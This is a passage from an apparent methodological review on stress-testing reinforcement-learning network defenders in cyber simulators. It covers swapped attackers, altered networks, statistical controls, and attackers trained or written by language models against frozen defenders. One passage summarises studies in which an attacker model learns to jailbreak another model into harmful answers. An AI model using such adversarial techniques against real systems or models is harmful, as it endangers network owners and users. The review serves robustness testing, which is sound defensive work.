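Swapping one scripted attacker for another is an in-model test. McFadden and colleagues did this in MiniCAGE with the direct attacker, B-line, and the more thorough one, Meander:

| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

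Against an unfamiliar attacker, the B-line defender's score fell by 85.1 points and the Meander defender's by only 18.0, but the smaller drop doesn't show that training against Meander gives a sturdier defender. B-line is much the easier attacker for a defender that knows it, so each defender needs to be compared with a specialist facing the same attacker. By that measure, the Meander defender did at least as badly, scoring 60.0 points worse than the specialist against B-line, while the B-line defender scored 43.1 points worse than the specialist against Meander.

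These figures are lower limits on avoidable loss, and for Meander the limit may be far too low. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), a study of six entries to the CAGE 2 competition, reports a defender that lost only 18.2 points to Meander over the same 100 steps in the original simulator. If such a score is possible in MiniCAGE, whose bugs and perhaps actions differ, the B-line defender's avoidable loss was about 86 points, which would be its entire drop.

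Compared with training against B-line alone, training against both attackers improved the score against Meander by 24.9 points but worsened the score against B-line by 21.2. On an even mix of the two attackers, these changes nearly cancel. Training against both scored −60.2 (95% interval −65.8 to −54.7), and training against B-line alone scored −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3). The intervals overlap so much that the data don't show which is better, although McFadden and colleagues count the result as a win for mixed training.

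The result also depends on how often each attacker turns up. If a share p of attacks come from Meander, the expected scores are about

−19.0 − 85.1p for the defender trained against B-line

−40.2 − 39.0p for the defender trained against both

The lines cross at p = 0.46, so the B-line specialist and mixed training score almost the same on the test's even mix of attackers. The specialist is the better choice if the owner expects mostly B-line attacks, and mixed training is better than the specialist if the owner expects mostly Meander attacks. Against whichever attacker it handles worse, mixed training scores −79.2, well ahead of the B-line specialist (−104.1) and about level with the Meander specialist (−79.0).

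An unfamiliar attacker can do more damage than a familiar one without being more skilled. Wolk and colleagues changed one rule in Meander, an attacker that never exploits a machine again after succeeding there, even if the defender has since cleaned it. The changed version, RandomMeander, picks any known machine at random, including ones it already holds, so it wastes many of its moves. Three simple baselines did better against it. The score for a rule that only restores machines improved from −192.6 to −175.2, and the score for doing nothing improved from −972.4 to −794.0. Yet five of the six learned defenders did worse, with one falling from −22.8 to −37.5. RandomMeander sometimes retakes a machine the defender has just cleaned, which the learned defenders had never seen in training.

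The sixth defender improved from −57.9 to −42.1, which the researchers suggest is because it was less closely fitted to its training attackers. It was still the worst of the six against RandomMeander. A poor training score has less room to fall, so a tester should look at the score after the change as well as the size of the drop.

Some defenders cope with an attacker they were not trained against. The defender in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025) uses a graph neural network, which processes each machine together with its connections instead of treating the network as one long list. A version trained only against Meander scored −15.9 on average against B-line, and a version trained only against B-line scored −20.8 against Meander. These scores are close to the −13.2 and −16.3 of the winning CAGE 2 entry, which used a separate policy for each attacker.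 The −20.8 is also far better than the −104.1 in MiniCAGE.

It is hard to say where the success came from, because the MiniCAGE defenders used an ordinary network with default settings and the two studies also differ in simulator and training method. Ramamurthy and Dhir don't report how the two versions did against their own training attackers, so we can't calculate any drop in performance. Another version of their defender, trained against both attackers, scored −41.8 against B-line on the standard network, much worse than the version trained without B-line. The cross-attacker results show that transfer between these two scripts is possible, but not that a graph network reliably provides it.

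Researchers can also change the attacker's goal. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) used two attackers with the same actions on a 50-machine network in Yawning Titan. One was a ransomware gang that needed 80% of the machines, and the other was a spy that needed data from one. Both attackers learned alongside the defender. The researchers conclude that a defender trained against one type can transfer to the other, though not optimally, and that training against both is better on average.

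The defenders' win rates were too low to give much support to either conclusion. The highest was 31%, for a defender trained against both types and facing ransomware. No defender stopped the spy more than 4.6% of the time, and even the one trained only against spies had hardly any skill to transfer. The win rates were low partly because the simulation's fixed monitoring detected only 60% of the attacker's activity. It is unclear how much of the loss was unavoidable, because Galinkin and colleagues had no defender that did well against the spy.

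Fewer experiments deal with benign users. Molina-Markham and colleagues had an attacker imitate ordinary users, but their defender was still learning. Researchers who swapped attackers or networks in the experiments described here left the ordinary users unchanged. Yet these users produce the false alarms a defender has to learn to ignore, and a defender may depend on their habits as much as on the attacker's. Doubling the false-alarm rate is one of the easiest tests on the list to run. Researchers should also count how often the defender disrupts users' work, since Hicks and colleagues note that a policy can defend successfully while interrupting much of the normal traffic.

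### Changing the network

Wolk and colleagues tested the same six defenders on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. In one, they swapped two enterprise servers, along with their operating systems. In another, they swapped four user machines and changed the order in which the attacker could discover hosts. These two networks have the same structure as the original with the labels moved around, so a defender trained on either should score as well as one trained on the original. The whole drop in score is therefore avoidable, and the researchers could work this out without training a reference defender.

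The drops were large. Their best entry, which combined 37 trained policies by voting, lost 11.5 points to B-line over 100 steps before the server swap and 56.3 after it. One reason is that each position in the observation stands for a fixed host, so the defender learns how to protect "the third machine" rather than, say, any server running Windows. Another is that each decoy works only on particular operating systems, so a decoy the defender had learned to place no longer suited the machine in that position.

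In the third altered network, every host kept its identity, but the attacker gained extra routes from the user machines to the enterprise servers. The same entry's score fell by 19.4 points against B-line but barely changed against Meander, because Meander takes all the user machines before moving on. Wolk and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three cases, because an organisation usually knows what its machines are but may not know every route between them.

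Ramamurthy and Dhir isolated the effect of position by shuffling the order in which the hosts appear without changing the network. The winning CAGE 2 entry's score fell from −13.2 to −699.1 against B-line and from −16.3 to −520.5 against Meander. In the organisers' runs, a defender that did nothing lost 1,134 points to B-line and 972 to Meander. The graph-based defenders' scores were identical to two decimal places before and after the shuffle. These defenders are designed to ignore the order of the hosts, so the result confirms that the design works as intended but is little evidence of how they would handle any other change. The main graph-based defender also did worse against B-line on the unshuffled network, losing about 29 more points than the winning entry.

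A defender that ignores the order of hosts can still depend on their number. Ramamurthy and Dhir also tested seven graph-based defenders of an earlier design by Nyberg and Johnson against Meander, on networks of seven sizes, from 10 to 16 hosts per subnet. Each defender did best on one size, presumably the one it had trained on, where it lost between 19 and 36 points. On every other size, it lost between 49 and 94. One extra host per subnet could be enough to cause the larger losses. On the 14-host network, the 13-host defender lost 84.6 points, at least 60 of which were avoidable, since the 14-host defender lost 24.6 there.

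Ramamurthy and Dhir's own defender lost no more than 19.4 points on any of the seven sizes. But they had fine-tuned it on those same seven networks, so the result shows that one policy can cover all seven, but not that it can handle a size it has never seen. They also tested defenders on a network that changes halfway through an episode. By the end, the standard defender was losing 2.84 points per step, close to the maximum of 3. A graph-based defender was losing 1.20, and a standard one trained on the new network was losing 0.59. The graph-based defender had also already trained on the new network, so its result doesn't show that it can handle an unseen network either.

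A change can also raise the defender's score by making the attacker's task harder. When Ramamurthy and Dhir enlarged the network to 1,000 hosts, their defender lost only 2.4 points to Meander. They acknowledge that designing a good attacker for a network of this size is difficult. Meander has to search every subnet, and 100 steps are far too few when each has 100 machines. A defender that did nothing might have scored almost as well. Testing one on the same network would show whether this is true, and would require no training.

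### Controls

Many of these experiments are hard to interpret because they lack a control. The most useful addition is a reference defender trained under the changed rules, with the same actions, information and amount of training as the original. The same test should also include simple baselines, such as doing nothing or always restoring, which help show whether the change made the task itself harder or easier.

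Training the same defender twice can give quite different policies, because the initial network weights and the events of training are partly random. Two-thirds of the papers in McFadden and colleagues' review paid too little attention to this variation, and 57.6% ignored it altogether. Extra test episodes can't make up for it. Suppose a tester trains N defenders and runs each for M episodes. Let σ_r be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes for one defender. The standard error of the overall average is then

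√(σ_r² / N + σ_e² / (N M))

If σ_r = 10 and σ_e = 20, testing one defender for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 10.0. Testing twenty defenders for 50 episodes each reduces the standard error to 2.3 with the same total number of episodes.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Extra runs narrow the 95% confidence interval, which by the usual formula extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average with five runs, 0.47 with 20, and 0.28 with 50. Five runs can therefore detect a collapse like the one in the turn-order test, but not a difference of a few points. Extra runs also take considerable computing time. Bates and colleagues used 25 runs for each combination of settings and 1,000 test episodes per trained defender, and their whole study took about 1,478 processor-days.

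The number of training runs a tester needs also depends on the claim. To judge a training method, the tester has to repeat the training of both the original defender and the reference. If the claim is about one finished defender that somebody intends to install, only the reference needs repeated training. The best reference run gives the tightest lower limit on avoidable loss. The tester should choose that run on one set of episodes and score it on another, because the best result out of 20 is probably due in part to luck.

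Comparing two defenders requires the interval for the difference between their results. If the results are independent and their intervals are ±a and ±b, the interval for the difference is about ±√(a² + b²). For the turn-order test, this gives an avoidable loss of 56.9 ± 7.2 points, which is clearly above zero. On the even mix, it gives mixed training an advantage of 1.2 ± 10.7 points over the B-line specialist, which could easily be a disadvantage. Even if none of the ten changes on the list had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% probability that at least one showed an effect at the 95% level by chance. A surprising result is therefore worth rerunning with new seeds before anyone acts on it.

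The choice of average can change the ranking too. Galinkin and colleagues report both the ordinary mean and the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores. Across both attackers, the defender with the best ordinary mean switched between two sub-policies, while the one with the best interquartile mean was a single policy trained against both types. A successful defence earned 5,000 points, so a few wins could raise the ordinary mean a lot. If a defender wins less than a quarter of its episodes, the interquartile mean discards nearly all of those wins. Neither average is suited to judging rare disasters. Bates and colleagues also report the average of the worst 5% of results, which is closer to what a network's owner would worry about.

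Changing one assumption at a time shows which change caused a drop in performance. In the network with the swapped user machines, Wolk and colleagues changed both the operating systems and the order of discovery, so their results can't show how much each contributed. But single changes can miss failures that occur only when two assumptions change together. Suppose an attacker strikes one machine every second step and a Restore takes one step. The defender would still keep up if the attacker struck on every step or if a Restore took two steps, but if both happened, it would fall one machine further behind every two steps. The ten rows make 45 pairs, which may be too many to test if each needs a retrained reference. It makes sense to start with pairs that strain the same resource, as these two strain the defender's time.

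## Training an attacker against the frozen defender

Adding a second scripted attacker tests the defender against only one more opponent. To find out whether the defender can cope with every attacker the rules allow, a tester has to look for the strongest one. Testers usually do this by freezing the defender and training an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. This is an in-model test because the attacker has only the actions the simulator already gives it. Researchers have used the same method to beat superhuman Go programs.

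### The best response as an MDP

When the defender was learning, the attacker was part of its environment. Freezing the defender reverses the roles. Start again from the model with both players in it, T(s' | s, a, b), where a is the defender's action and b is the attacker's. The frozen policy picks a with probability π(a | s), so average over its choices:

T_π(s' | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s' | s, a, b)

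The attacker's reward is whatever the defender loses. If R(s, a, b) is the defender's expected reward for the step, the attacker receives

r_π(s, b) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · R(s, a, b)

The defender's action doesn't appear on the left-hand side of either equation. Together with the same states and discount factor, the two equations define an ordinary MDP in which the attacker is the only player. The optimal policy in that MDP is the attacker's best response to π.

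Suppose the attacker has user access to a server, and in that state the frozen defender restores the server 70% of the time and otherwise only monitors it. If an attempt to gain root access succeeds unless the defender restores the server on that step, the attempt has a 30% chance of success. The attacker's learning algorithm treats this chance as part of the environment.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who tampers with a frozen defender's state, observations, actions or rewards. They divide each time step into four parts, one for each kind of tampering, and prove that the attacker's problem is an MDP whose optimal policy is the best attack. That policy can be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising.

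An attacker can sometimes exploit a defender that is this predictable. *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) trained both sides in a small CybORG network with five machines and 12-step games, where attacker and defender move at the same time. Suppose the attacker has just gained user access to the main server. If the defender always restores the server at once, the attacker can break in again every turn and keep forcing restores. If the defender always waits, the attacker takes root access and scores more. Because the attacker can beat either fixed choice, the better defenders mixed the two. A tester should therefore freeze the defender's method of choosing actions as well as its network weights, because the best response to a defender that samples from its action probabilities may differ from the best response to one that always takes the most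 likely action.

### Memory and hidden information

If the defender sees only alerts and has no memory, the attacker still faces an MDP with the same states. The only change is that Σ_o O(o | s) π(a | o) replaces π(a | s), where O(o | s) is the probability of alerts o in state s.

Memory makes the state larger. Suppose the defender holds a memory h, updates it to h' when new alerts arrive, and then acts on h'. Its next action now depends on h as well as on the network, so the attacker's MDP needs the pair (s, h) as its state:

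T_π(s', h' | s, h, b) = Pr(h' | s, h) · Σ_a π(a | h') · T(s' | s, a, b)

Here Pr(h' | s, h) is the probability that the alerts in state s turn h into h'. McMahan and colleagues extend their proof to defenders with a limited memory in the same way. The best attack may then exploit the memory, for example by setting off a harmless alert early because the defender will react to it later.

These equations assume that the attacker sees the whole state, but a real intruder doesn't know which services are decoys or what the defender remembers. An attacker with partial information faces a POMDP and needs a memory of its own, which makes the best attack much harder to find. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker who sees everything can compute the best attack in polynomial time, but for a player who sees only part of the state, even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find.

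Even the easier problem is too large to solve exactly in the standard simulators. A network of 13 hosts, each with five levels of attacker progress from undiscovered to full control, has about 1.2 billion combinations before counting decoys or memory. Testers therefore train attackers by trial and error, and the resulting attack may be much weaker than the best response.

### Exploitability

A policy's exploitability measures how much worse its worst case is than it has to be. McDonald defines it as the gap between the policy's expected return against its worst opponent and the return that the best worst-case policy would guarantee. In the notation used earlier,

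exploitability(π) = max_π' min_c V(π', c, M) − min_c V(π, c, M)

This is never negative, and it is zero for a policy with the best possible guarantee. It compares the defender with a policy that has to be ready for all attackers, unlike avoidable loss, which uses a policy tuned to one particular attacker.

The four-machine network is small enough to work out both terms. The attacker can strike any two machines per step. Policy A, which restores workstations before the server, lost 1,000 points when the attacker struck the server and a workstation on every step. A best response is to strike the server and one workstation on the first step and then only workstations. Once the server is compromised, A doesn't restore it while any workstation alarm is sounding, so striking it again wastes a strike. Against this attack, A loses 10 points on the first step, 11 on the second and 12 on each of the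 other 98, or 1,197 in total, which is the most it can lose.

Policy B, which restores the server first, can't lose more than 297 points to any attacker with two strikes per step. The server is always clean at the end of a step, and the number of compromised workstations grows by at most one per step. The earlier calculation showed that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. B's exploitability is therefore 0 and A's is 1,197 − 297 = 900. In the training model, where the attacker has one strike per step, both policies have an exploitability of 0, so even a perfect search within that model would find no fault in A.

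Neither term is known exactly in a full simulator, but training opponents for both sides gives an estimate. After 100 rounds in McDonald's network, newly trained attackers typically scored a little over 5 points against the latest defenders, and newly trained defenders held the latest attackers below 4. If those opponents were close to best responses, the best guarantee is around 4 or 5 points, and the latest defenders were within a point or two of it. The first defender, trained against an attacker that moved at random, had conceded only 0.02 points per game.

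### Setting up the search

An early attack on a frozen CybORG defender, described in *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), illustrates most of the choices. Meijer trained the defender on the CAGE 2 network against both of the active scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, with ordinary users present. Over 100 steps, the defender lost 23.4 points to B-line and 27.5 to Meander. B-line gained root access to the operational server in 0.5% of episodes, and Meander never did. An attacker trained against the frozen defender gained root access in 99.7% of episodes and increased the defender's loss to 119.3 points. The defender still stopped the final Impact action in 59.4% of episodes, usually by restoring the server at the last moment. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, that figure fell to 49.4%.

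*What the attacker may see.* Meijer's attacker saw only what an intruder in the simulator would see and could influence the defender only through its own moves. This setup tests a realistic threat. To support a claim about every permitted attacker, the tester should also try one that sees the true state, the decoys and the defender's memory. The result is more convincing if that attacker also fails after a thorough search. Even a restricted attacker can practise against an exact copy of the defender for millions of steps, whereas a real intruder would need to steal such a copy or build a good imitation.

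*Reward.* The negative of the defender's score is the right reward in theory, but it can be hard to learn from. Meijer tried it, but it didn't produce a successful attacker. The defender loses points on every step that a machine is compromised, so an attacker with the opposite reward can keep earning points while doing nothing. She instead rewarded root access only when it was newly gained, added bonuses for scanning and exploiting the operational server, and raised the reward for an Impact from 10 points to 25.

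Changes like these can alter what the search measures. In some of Meijer's trials, the attacker kept retaking a machine that the defender kept restoring. This hurt the defender's score, but Meijer wanted an attacker that reached the server, so she changed the reward to discourage it. A tester measuring exploitability should keep such an attack. Masukawa and colleagues had the opposite problem in CyberWheel, where their attacker earned points for damaging decoys while the defender earned points for luring it to them. Both scores rose together until the researchers added a penalty for touching decoys. Whatever reward the attacker trains on, the tester should choose the final attacker by the defender's actual score.

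Meijer's attacker couldn't learn against the full defender from scratch, so she first trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored. It learned to reach and disrupt the server within 25 steps. Against the full defender, it still couldn't get out of the first subnet, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that the defender was robust. After 2 million more training steps, the attacker had root access to the server in nearly every episode.

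### Trident

Most trained attackers choose one action at a time. In *TRIDENT*, published in August 2026, Masukawa and colleagues instead had a language model write the attacker's code and learn from how well it performed. One round of training works as follows:

1. A parser and a language model condense the log of an earlier attack into a summary.
2. A second language model, the planner, reads the summary and writes a strategy.
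3. A third model turns the strategy into a Python program, with up to three attempts to repair errors.
4. The program attacks the frozen defender for a whole episode.
5. The planner receives a reward based on the events in the log, such as root access gained or exploits failed.

Only the planner learns. It writes eight strategies for each summary, and if strategy i earns reward r_i, its training signal is

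A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes strategies with a positive signal more likely and the others less likely. The planner makes one decision per episode instead of one at each of CAGE 4's 500 steps, so training doesn't have to determine which of hundreds of actions contributed to the result.

In CAGE 4, the model rewrites only three functions of the standard attacker, which set the probabilities of the next action, the priority of each host and the handling of new observations. In CyberWheel, it rewrites only the choice of target. Trident therefore searches among variants of the scripted attacker, although Masukawa and colleagues describe its output as a complete attack policy. Starting from the scripted attacker guarantees a program that can carry out an intrusion, but the search misses attacks with a different structure.

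They trained a separate planner against each of five defenders. KEEP is the graph-based defender described earlier. H-MARL 3 and H-MARL 4 are two versions of a defender that hands tasks such as investigation and recovery to separate policies. MARL is a simpler team of five agents that learn separately. For comparison, they also trained attackers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran the planner's underlying model without training.

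| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | Untrained model | Trident | Extra points lost to Trident | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL 3 | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| H-MARL 4 | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| CyberWheel's defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

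The scores are averages over three runs. Trident's averages include programs that crashed, while the untrained model's don't, so the benefit of training is if anything larger than the table suggests. Every CAGE 4 defender lost at least 700 more points to Trident than to the script it is usually tested against. This is strong evidence against the claim that these defenders can handle any attacker under the same rules. The planner has only 7 billion parameters, so a larger one might well do more damage.

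One of the programs for CAGE 4 gave hosts where it had root access three times the priority of hosts it had only discovered. This resembles Wrecker, the attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote by hand, which also prefers to return to machines it already holds. Two different methods therefore suggest a similar weakness.

### What the 628% average means

*TRIDENT* reports a headline average drop of 628% in score across the four CAGE 4 defenders. Each percentage is the extra loss divided by the size of the defender's score against the standard script, so a defender that started well gets a large percentage for a modest loss. H-MARL 3 lost 717 extra points, or 541%, while H-MARL 4 lost 1,301, or only 138%. Even against Trident, H-MARL 3 scored better than H-MARL 4 had against the standard script.

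The percentages also depend on where the designers put zero. Suppose they had added 1 point to the reward on every step. Episodes always last 500 steps, so every score would rise by 500 and no attack or defence would become better or worse relative to another. H-MARL 3 would then fall from 367 to −350, a drop of 195%, and H-MARL 4 from −441 to −1,742, a drop of 295%. H-MARL 4 would now have the larger percentage drop instead of H-MARL 3, although the attacks are the same.

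How to average the defenders' results is another arbitrary choice. Adding up the four scores before calculating the percentage gives a drop of 376%, from −1,447 to −6,892. The average extra loss of 1,361 points per episode is easier to interpret, and reporting the four losses separately is better still.

It also helps to compare losses with a fixed reference point, such as Rice and colleagues' score of −6,593 for a defender that does nothing in CAGE 4. As a share of that score, KEEP's loss rose from 3% to 32%, H-MARL 3's from 2% to 13%, H-MARL 4's from 14% to 34%, and MARL's from 3% to 26%. This scale is only rough because the reference score comes from the standard attacker. A tester could improve it by running Trident's programs against a defender that does nothing.

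The 99% drop in CyberWheel measures something different, because that defender earns points when the attacker falls for decoys. One of Trident's programs learned to abandon a host after repeated failures, which often mean the host is a decoy. A score near zero shows that the defender stopped earning those points, but not how many real servers it lost. An attacker that did nothing might also bring the score close to zero, and would be an easy control to run.

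### When the attacker is weak

In the Trident experiments, H-MARL 4 lost 941 points to the standard script but only 315 to a PPO attacker trained specifically to beat it, so the PPO attacker made the defender look much better than the script did. GPT-4o, an older and larger model not trained for the task, wrote programs that also did slightly less damage than the script, with the defender losing 845 points.

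A true best response does at least as much damage as the script, because the attacker could always choose to follow the script. The PPO attacker therefore fell at least 626 points short of the best response, or at least 1,927 judging by Trident's result. It may have struggled because it chose from every combination of action and host, and the simulator treated invalid choices as doing nothing. Short training may also have contributed, since the PPO attacker trained for 4 million steps and KEEP for 250 million, although Trident trained for only 1.2 million. Against the CyberWheel defender, PPO drove the score slightly lower than Trident did.

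An experiment from May 2026 gives an even sharper contrast. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, tested the CAGE 4 defender H-MARL Expert against three kinds of attacker, with 200 episodes for each version:

| Attacker | Episodes with at least one host compromised |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |
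| Language model alone, best of 14 | 30% |
| Both combined, four versions | 91–100% |

In the combined attacker, a frozen language model sets a goal and a target every 20 steps, or sooner if an action fails, and a trained controller chooses each action. The version with a 100% success rate used a small model that succeeded in only 1% of episodes on its own.

These percentages are better evidence about the attackers than about the defender, because an episode counts as a success if the attacker compromises one host at any time, even if the defender restores it immediately. One combined version succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes with a total of 541 exploit, escalation and impact actions, or fewer than three per episode. Shaikh and colleagues don't give the defender's score or a result for the standard script, which might also compromise at least one host in nearly every episode.

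The result was 0% because the attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone kept repeating one scanning action. Shaikh and colleagues had designed the reward for the combined attacker and didn't tune it for this one, and they say the result isn't the best that reinforcement learning could do. The PPO attackers in *TRIDENT* support this, since they roughly doubled H-MARL 3's loss. A longer run might not have helped. Shaikh and colleagues stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, which can happen just as easily when an attacker is stuck on a useless action as when it has learned to attack well.

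Suppose a tester had seen only the first row of the table. With no successes in 200 episodes, the usual 95% limit puts that attacker's success rate below about 1.5%. The estimate is precise, but it applies to that attacker alone, and another attacker succeeded every time against the same defender. In symbols, any attacker ĉ that a search produces satisfies

min_c V(π, c, M₀) ≤ V(π, ĉ, M₀)

so a harmless attacker leaves the worst case open. More test episodes measure the right-hand side more accurately and do nothing to close the gap between the two sides.

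A search that finds no weakness is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although some controls can strengthen it. The trained attacker should do at least as well as every scripted one. If it doesn't, the search has failed, and the tester should report that. Starting the attacker as a copy of the best script makes it more likely to meet this standard. The tester can also plant a fault in a copy of the defender, for instance by making it ignore alarms from one server, and check whether the same search finds it. If the search misses the planted fault, finding none in the real defender is little evidence of robustness.

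### How many attackers to train

Independent training runs can produce attackers of very different strength. Masukawa and colleagues trained a version of Trident against H-MARL 3 three times without repeated attempts to repair its code. The three attackers drove the score to −646, −741 and −1,358. The full version was much steadier, with all three runs between −843 and −856, and the researchers reasonably preferred it as a training method. They treat the −1,358 as an outlier. For somebody judging the defender, it is the most important of the six results, because it shows that the defender can score more than 500 points below the −850 in the main comparison.

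A tester should therefore report the most damaging attacker as well as the average, after rerunning that attacker on new episodes to remove the effect of luck. The number of failed runs matters too. If each run has a probability q of finding a serious weakness, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)^k. After three runs that all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is 63%. It falls to 26% after ten failures and 14% after twenty. These limits apply only to the search method used. Twenty repeats of the PPO attack with the poorly matched reward might all have ended in the same useless scanning, so some runs should use different methods.

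Repeated runs can also find more than one weakness. A best response needs only one winning method, and the attacker's MDP doesn't reward finding a second. Two studies from November 2026 measured how attacks become less varied during training in a different field, where one language model learns to write requests that get another to give harmful answers. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded the attacker only for success and also updated the defender. The study measured diversity as the average distance between attacks written for the same goal, using a separate model that represents texts as points in space. In three runs, diversity fell to 61–63% of its starting level while the attacks became more successful.

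In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the attacker lost diversity sooner against a frozen defender than against one that was also learning. After 12 training updates, it kept 50% of its diversity against the frozen defender and 89% against the learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference in timing could partly be chance.

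The attacker abandoned methods that still worked. Late in training against the frozen defender, between 80% and 92% of the attacks began with the same four words. Over roughly the same period, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60% of the time and the others 47%. A slightly better method can displace the others because of how the training signal is calculated. Tava used the same formula for A_i as Trident, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If half the attacks in a large group succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 47% of the time, the average reward is 0.535 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. The better method then gets an average signal of about +0.13 and the other gets about −0.13, so training makes the second method rarer even though it beats the defender nearly half the time.

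These studies include no comparable measurement for attackers in network simulators, whose rewards usually include partial progress. But Trident's reward contains no bonus for variety either. If its attackers narrow in the same way, the final program could use only one of several attacks that work. A tester can save attackers from earlier in training, when they may still be using other methods. It also makes sense to block or penalise a winning method once the search finds it, then train again to see whether the defender has a second weakness.

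### Inspecting how the attacker wins

A score can't show whether two attackers use the same weakness, or whether the weakness is real. Meijer replayed episodes and found that her attacker sometimes returned to a user machine it already held and escalated its privileges there again. The defender then restored that machine, which gave the attacker another step to work from a more valuable one. The attacker had also learned that it could reach the operational server from any enterprise machine once it knew the server's address, whereas the scripted attackers always used the same route. These weaknesses need different repairs, because the distraction exploits the defender's priorities while the extra routes exploit its lack of experience with attackers that use them.

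Counts of actions were less informative. The trained attacker's mix of scans, exploits and other moves was roughly between those of B-line and Meander, neither of which could beat the defender. About 7% of its actions were invalid, so it was far from perfect.

Inspection can also reveal faults in the simulator. CAGE 2 was built for training defenders, and Meijer found that parts of the attacker's side didn't work properly for an attacker that learns. Some successful exploits gave the attacker root access, but the simulator then rejected any action that relied on it. After the defender restored a machine, the attacker's observation still showed the access it had lost. These faults didn't affect the scripted attackers, which hadn't needed the features, but they would make good moves look useless to a trained attacker, and the defender would seem stronger than it was. Meijer corrected both faults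 before training. Other faults could favour the attacker, so before attributing a loss to a weakness in the defender, a tester should check that each decisive move would also work under the simulator's intended rules.

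## Giving the attacker actions the model left out

A trained attacker can only combine the moves its simulator offers, so it can't expose a fault like policy A's in the four-machine network, which appears only when the attacker can strike twice in one step. To find such faults, the tester has to add moves to the simulator, keep the defender frozen, and train an attacker that can use the new moves.

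### Adding an action to the simulator

Let B₀ be the attacker's original actions and B₊ the new ones. For the original actions, the extended model M₁ keeps the transition function of the old model M₀:

T₁(s' | s, a, b) = T₀(s' | s, a, b) for every b in B₀

For each new action, the tester writes down when the attacker may use it, what it changes, how long it takes, how often it succeeds, and how likely the defender's monitoring is to detect it. For example, a stealthy exploit might work wherever the ordinary exploit would and give the same user-level access, but alert the defender only 10% of the time.

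The simulator also needs a way to represent each added action's effect. *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), which describes defenders trained in the abstract simulator Yawning Titan, reports that the simulator records few facts about each machine, which restricts the available actions and makes it difficult to add attackers with different techniques. For example, to include an action that floods a machine with traffic, a simulator must at least record whether the machine's services still work.

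The frozen defender's inputs can't change. A CAGE 2 defender that receives four bits per host has no place for a new kind of alert, so the tester must decide which existing bits a flood would set. If it sets none, the defender can't react to the flood. If it sets the same bits as a break-in, the defender may restore machines that nobody has broken into. This choice could affect the result as much as the flood itself, so the tester should report it.

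An attacker can always ignore the new actions, which gives the tester two useful checks. First, the old scripted attackers should score exactly as they did before. Second, the worst case can't improve for the defender:

min V(π, c, M₁) over attackers using B₀ and B₊ ≤ min V(π, c, M₀) over attackers using B₀

If a trained attacker does less damage after gaining an action, the search has missed a better attack.

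### Choosing realistic additions

The attacker's actions in CAGE 2 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks, according to *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026). The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, such as reconnaissance or privilege escalation. A tester can search these groups for techniques that the simulator lacks but the network's owner has reason to expect.

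Some added actions would give the attacker too much power. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, object to experiments in which the attacker directly edits the defender's observations or rewards. Observations and rewards come from logs and network data, which an organisation can protect by other means, such as cryptography. An attacker who could rewrite them would have little need to start by fooling the defender's policy. A more realistic attacker changes what the defender sees by acting on the network. It might use a machine it controls to send files as an ordinary user would, or to replace programs so that users' actions fail.

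They divide the design of such an attack into two problems: finding an observation that would push the defender towards a bad decision, and finding the actions most likely to produce it. They wrote this for an attacker who corrupts a defender's training, but it also applies to a frozen defender. The tester can search for alerts that make the defender restore the wrong machine, then check whether any realistic sequence of moves would trigger them.

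An added action can also be so strong that it decides the result by itself. Suppose an attack needs three exploits to reach the server, and monitoring detects each one independently with probability d. The chance that the defender gets no alert from any of them is (1 − d)³, which is about 0.01% at the original detection rate of 95%, 0.8% at 80%, 12.5% at 50%, and 73% at 10%. At a detection rate of zero, with no other signs of the attack, every defender would be guessing. Testing several rates is therefore more informative than testing one extreme, because it shows the rate at which a defender starts to fail.

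If a reference defender trained in the extended model also loses badly, the new action may have made the task nearly impossible. Giving the attacker a realistic penalty for using the action makes this less likely.

### Flooding and stealth in CAGE 2

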